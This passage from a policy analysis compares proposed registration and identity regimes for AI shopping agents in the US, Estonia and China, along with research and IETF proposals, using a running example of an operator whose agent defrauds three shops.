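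Certifiers would publish standards for agents and periodically check that providers meet them. A provider with a current certificate gets a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance, which means it is presumed to have met its duties unless an accuser shows otherwise. The FTC can't recognise a certifier that a single provider or large platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. It could still recognise a certifier with three equal clients, which would lose a third of its income if it failed one of them. The rule also doesn't stop providers from choosing and paying their own certifiers, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

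### Whom the duties protect

The FTC can deregister a provider if it or its agent breaches the draft's duties. Most of those duties protect the user. The agent must keep the user's data safe and use it only for the job, follow the user's directions, and avoid serving itself at the user's expense. It can't hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

An agent that steals from shops on its user's instructions is loyal in this sense. The FTC could invoke the broadest duty, to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, and argue that prudent people don't defraud shops. But the draft doesn't settle the point, and it leaves harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes to a working group of federal agencies, which would only develop proposals.

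Shops also cannot complain to the FTC under the bill, though users, large platforms and agents can. When the FTC sets a fine, it must treat each affected user as a separate violation, but the bill has no similar rule for affected shops.

Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they do and show them to the user on request. These records could be good evidence in a dispute, but the user may order the agent to delete them, as the operator in the three-shop case presumably would.

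Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't specify when an agent can legally commit its user to a purchase, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without permission. Anyone keeping a conduct record would have to make their own rules for such cases or wait for a court to decide who was at fault.

### Refusals that the public can read

Large platforms could block an agent if its provider hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity, or if the customer has withdrawn consent. Platforms would also set privacy and security standards, file them with the FTC for publication, and block agents that don't meet them.

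A refusal under those standards leads to several further steps:

1. The platform reports its reasons to the FTC and explains to the provider what was wrong.
2. The provider gets a set period to fix the problem. The June draft puts "14 calendar days" in brackets, which usually marks a figure that the drafters haven't settled. The platform can keep the agent out until the provider shows that it meets the standards.
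3. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by what the platform submitted. The draft sets no deadline for a decision.
4. The report becomes public, without personal information or sensitive business data.

This is much fairer than the card industry's list of terminated merchants, because the provider learns that it was refused and why, and can appeal to someone other than the company that made the decision. The lack of a deadline for ruling on appeals is a serious weakness, though, since a small provider that waits six months may have no customers left by the time it wins.

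The published reports would be the closest thing in the bill to a conduct record. Only large platforms would file them, so nobody could flood the record with reports from invented witnesses. But platforms would also have to report *suspected* violations of their standards, and the draft makes every report public, so a suspicion could be published before anyone had tested it.

Platforms also have their own interests, since a marketplace with its own shopping agent gains by turning away a competitor's. The public reports may be more useful for exposing this than for warning shops about bad agents.

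The reporting duty, the repair period and the appeal apply only to refusals under the privacy and security standards. The right to block repeated fraud is in a separate subsection that includes none of them. A platform that relied on that right might not have to publish anything, and the provider would have to file a general complaint instead of an appeal. The public record could therefore be least complete for fraud, which other shops most need to be warned about.

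The other gap is that the reports may leave out the names of the people and companies that run agents. If a person runs their own agent, their name is personal information and must be removed. The draft doesn't specify whether a company's name counts as sensitive business data. Without names, readers would learn how often platforms refuse agents and why, but not which agents to avoid. The FTC could publish a registration number instead, although a number that identifies one person would raise the same problem.

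### The three shops on and off a marketplace

If the three shops sell through their own websites, the bill does almost nothing for them. None has 50 million customers, so the agent doesn't need to register to deal with them, and nobody has to report what it did.

Suppose instead that all three sell through one large marketplace, which sees all three disputes. It could call this repeated fraud, a term the draft doesn't define, and block the agent. The operator might argue that the copy is a different agent, but the bill gives an agent no more access than its user has. If the marketplace has grounds to close the operator's own account, doing so also shuts out every copy that acts for that account, which makes the customer account more useful here than the new registry.

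If the shops use three different marketplaces, each marketplace sees one disputed order and has no reason to think the fraud was repeated, so somebody would have to pool the reports. A reporting bureau run for the platforms could match complaints using the FTC's registration, which would also identify the copy. The bill leaves the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main US law on credit bureaus, unchanged. That law lets people see and dispute their files, and it might well cover a bureau's reports on agents that individuals run.

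Deregistration would be a stronger penalty than any one platform's block. In the earlier deterrence example, if large platforms provide 70% of an agent's business, losing them all permanently would deter a theft of up to $69.30. If the owner can register a new company and loses only ten rounds of that income, the limit drops to $6.63. The draft leaves the deregistration procedure to the FTC and doesn't bar the owner from re-registering through another company, so the strength of the penalty depends largely on how the FTC writes that rule.

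An operator might also avoid registration entirely. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's web browser and deal with a site as if they were the user. The bill assumes that agents will use a separate access point, where a platform can check them, but a thief has good reason to use the same one as human users.

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that the technical prerequisites for Warner's bill are not yet in place, which may be why he first published it as a draft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, would have 180 days after the bill became law to find or write suitable standards. The standards would cover how to verify an agent's identity and registration, withdraw its authority in real time and keep records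 that others can audit. NIST could choose a transparency log for registrations and withdrawals, which would let shops prove what the registry showed when an order was placed.

### A companion bill on incidents

Warner's Secure AI Development Act, part of the same package, would create a public database of AI security and safety incidents and a way to determine their causes, which victims often can't see. Reporting would be voluntary.

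According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the bill's proposed AI database is modelled on aviation safety reporting. The US voluntary reporting programme removes identifying details before publication, which encourages pilots to admit mistakes. A similar database for AI would help developers find common faults, but it wouldn't help the fourth shop, which needs to know about one particular operator. The bill would also create a public registry of the most advanced models on the market, but that wouldn't identify the operator either.

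### One code per person in Estonia

Estonia's plan has shrunk since 17 June 2026, when Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal for official "AI ID codes". Agents would be able to act for people, companies or other organisations within limits that others could verify and audit. For example, a principal might let an agent only view data, prepare a document or draw up a payment, or might set a maximum amount (Estonian Government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026).

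Limits like these would make some offences easy to define. If an agent with a €500 limit tries to spend €600, the bank can record a breach without guessing anyone's intentions. The limits would help less with the three-shop fraud, since the agent may have been authorised to spend the $400 and then lied about the delivery.

In September, *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026), by Liina Vahtras, Estonia's minister of economy and industry, discussed what a registration framework could look like. By October, the plan was that only individuals could register in the first stage, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that a shared register would link each agent's code to a person, so that the authorities could check whom the agent was acting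 for.

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous in that form, and recommended that ministries not approve it. When the deadline passed, the State Chancellery had endorsed the draft, but none of the ministries had.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, objected that registration doesn't make an agent secure. He said the agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to Estonia's ID card or the apps people use in its place. If users gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection, he argued, overall security would fall. Vahtras replied that the codes are meant to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name and don't give agents identities of their own.

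That reply makes sense if the code is only a label for honest users, but it doesn't answer Ansper's objection if shops or officials rely on the code as proof of who sent the agent. A conduct record needs an identifier that strangers can't use. If the thief in the three-shop case copied another person's code, all three complaints would point to an innocent person, and the better the shops were at sharing them, the more they would harm that person.

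The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November to amend the Public Information Act and let people register a "unique agent code", Teige (2026) reported the next day in *Estonia's Code for AI*. Parliament still has to vote on it.

If each person had only one code and it was properly authenticated, the code would be very hard to get rid of. The state already knows its residents and could refuse anyone a second code, so a swindler who wanted a hundred codes would need a hundred people to lend theirs. The three shops would all see the same code, and the copy would have to use it too. Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable pseudonyms would achieve something similar with more privacy, since an Estonian code that worked everywhere would let a pharmacy and a landlord link their records on the same person.

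However, nobody would collect the shops' complaints. Daily Baltic describes no conduct record and no procedure for complaining about a code or suspending it. The shops could report the theft to the police, who could presumably use the register to find the person. To share warnings, the shops would need a reporting bureau. A public list of complaints would be unsuitable because each code identifies a living person, who may have a right to have old entries erased.

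The plan's narrow scope is a bigger obstacle. Companies that operate agents can't register in the first stage, and the draft would allow individuals to register but apparently not require it. Honest users may want a code, but thieves will leave it off, and a shop often can't tell an agent without a code from a human customer. Codes would start to protect shops only if shops could recognise agents without them and turned those agents away.

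If the government later lets people register several agents, it should keep one permanent code for each person and link their agents' codes to it. Otherwise, each new agent will start with no record of its owner's earlier agents.

### Central codes in China

China's GB/Z 185-2026 guidance documents describe identity codes for agents, which are allocated centrally and can be suspended or revoked. A May 2026 policy adds plans for a registration platform. Mandatory national standards in China have the prefix GB and recommended ones have GB/T, while GB/Z marks technical guidance, which companies can ignore unless a regulation, a customer or a platform requires it. The policy plan sets goals for officials, and companies would have to register only once a binding rule required it.

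The allocating body could suspend an agent's code while it investigates an accusation and revoke the code if it upholds the accusation. Every shop that checked codes would then turn the agent away, even if it had never heard of the three victims. This comes closest to protecting the fourth shop without showing it any complaints.

The suspension immediately stops a copy that shares the original's code. A copy with its own code is harder to deal with, because the allocating body has to notice that the applicant is the same operator. A central body is well placed to do that if it verifies principals and searches for earlier offences before it issues a code.

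The status of a code is a very limited record of conduct, though. A shop that sees "suspended" can't tell theft from a software fault, so a stationery shop would have to refuse an agent whose only offence was a data leak. If all shops checked the codes, a mistaken suspension would be as damaging as a universal ban. If three false complaints could trigger a suspension, a competitor would need to place only three cheap orders to cause one.

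The obvious system to build on these codes is a public registry of their status. A transparency log would be a valuable addition, but it would protect operators from a dishonest official only if people outside the government could monitor it.

### Private identifiers from third-party registries

In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that third-party registries issue agents PPIDs, which differ from shop to shop. A registry would hold a profile of the agent, and shops would check more of that profile as orders got larger. The checks would range from confirming that the identifier exists to confirming how much the agent may spend. The registry would reveal the agent's principal only under due process. This is a research proposal, so nobody is required to follow it.

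In the three-shop case, only the registry can link the victims' three identifiers to one principal. Suppose an order for the principal's name costs $500. No shop would pay that to recover $400. Together the shops have lost $1,200 and would gain by splitting the cost, but they don't know that the same principal is behind all three losses.

The registry could tell each shop that two others had complained about the same principal, without naming anyone. This would reveal more than the identifier's existence but less than the principal's name. The shops could then bring one case and split the cost. Before sending the notice, the registry should check that the complaints come from real customers, or somebody could use fake complaints to find out which identifiers belong to the same principal.

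To protect the fourth shop, the registry could record in the agent's profile whether the principal has failed to pay after a ruling. The judge at the medieval fair gave merchants much the same information. A shop that already asks whether an identifier exists would learn about unpaid rulings from the same request, without seeing what the agent had bought or from whom. The record would also appear for the copy, as long as the registry attaches it to the principal.

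That would turn the registry into a reporting bureau. It could charge shops for the answer, accept complaints only from shops whose agents or customers it knows, and appoint someone else to decide disputes. But it would no longer be a neutral list of names, since a mark from it could put an operator out of business.

If there are several registries, an operator can also escape complaints by registering the original agent with one and a copy with another that has no complaints on file. With five registries that don't cooperate, an offender can do this four times under the same name.

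The registries could close this gap without pooling their customer files. Each could use a shared secret to compute a fingerprint of every principal with an unpaid ruling, and check new applicants against the others' fingerprints. A registry that found a match would look more closely at that applicant, and would learn nothing about anyone else. This works only if the registries verify legal identities and agree on what counts as an offence. Even one registry that refused to join would attract swindlers, and shops would have to stop accepting its identifiers.

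### Proposals at the IETF

Most IETF proposals relevant to agent identity are individual drafts, and their presence at the IETF is little evidence of support. Of the proposals discussed below, only the SCITT architecture has advanced beyond that stage, and it has no special rules for agents.

| Proposal | Standing at the IETF | What it identifies | What it could record about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
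| SCITT architecture | Proposed standard | The signer and subject of a statement | Signed complaints, true or false |
| Agent Name Service v2 | Individual draft | An agent's version under a web domain | Registrations and revocations only |
| AGTP Identifier Chain | Individual draft | An agent and its owner | A chain of the agent's actions |
| Agent Identity Registry System | Individual draft | An approved security device | Nothing, but other services could link reports |
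| Agent Auditing Architecture | Individual draft | An agent, its user and a shared task | Actions, for auditors to examine |

These drafts differ in how easily the copy could get a new identity. Under the AGTP proposal, all three shops see the owner's permanent number, and the copy has the same number unless the owner has registered under a second one. Under the device registry, the operator can get a new identity by running the copy on another laptop. Under the Agent Name Service, the operator needs only a new web domain, which usually costs a few dollars.

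The audit architecture would help after the false claims were filed. Its records could show that the operator told the agent to file them, if the auditor got the records from a service that the operator doesn't control. SCITT could preserve the three shops' complaints so that nobody could quietly delete them. The fourth shop still wouldn't know whom it was dealing with under either system, so both would work best in support of one of the other regimes.

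### The regimes compared

The fourth shop would not see all three complaints under any of the four main regimes as proposed. The last two rows of the table describe what somebody could add and what would happen to the copy.

| | US AI AGENT Act | Estonia's agent code | China's identity codes | Hadfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Bill in committee | Bill with cabinet approval | Voluntary guidance and a policy plan | Researchers' proposal |
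| What it identifies | The provider | One agent per person at first | The agent | The agent, differently at each shop |
| Who holds the link to the principal | The provider, and any platform where the user has an account | The state's register | The central system, if it verifies principals | A third-party registry |
| Conduct on record | Platforms' refusals and suspicions, without personal details | None in the October plan | At most, the status of the code | None, though a registry could add it |
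| Who can suspend or delist | The FTC for providers, platforms for agents | Presumably the state | The allocating body | Presumably the registry |
| Appeal | To the FTC, for refusals on privacy or security grounds | Presumably an administrative court | Administrative review, if a state body decides | Due process before disclosure, but no separate appeal against a bad record |
| Designs it could carry | A public registry of refusals, a bureau for platforms, and a log of registrations | A bureau, once the codes are secure | A public registry of status, with a log | Local memory, or a bureau run by the registry |
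| The copy in the three-shop fraud | Kept out if a large marketplace closes the operator's account | Recognisable if the operator registered and shops share reports | Kept out if it shares the suspended code or the allocating body spots the operator | Recognisable to the same registry, but not to another one |
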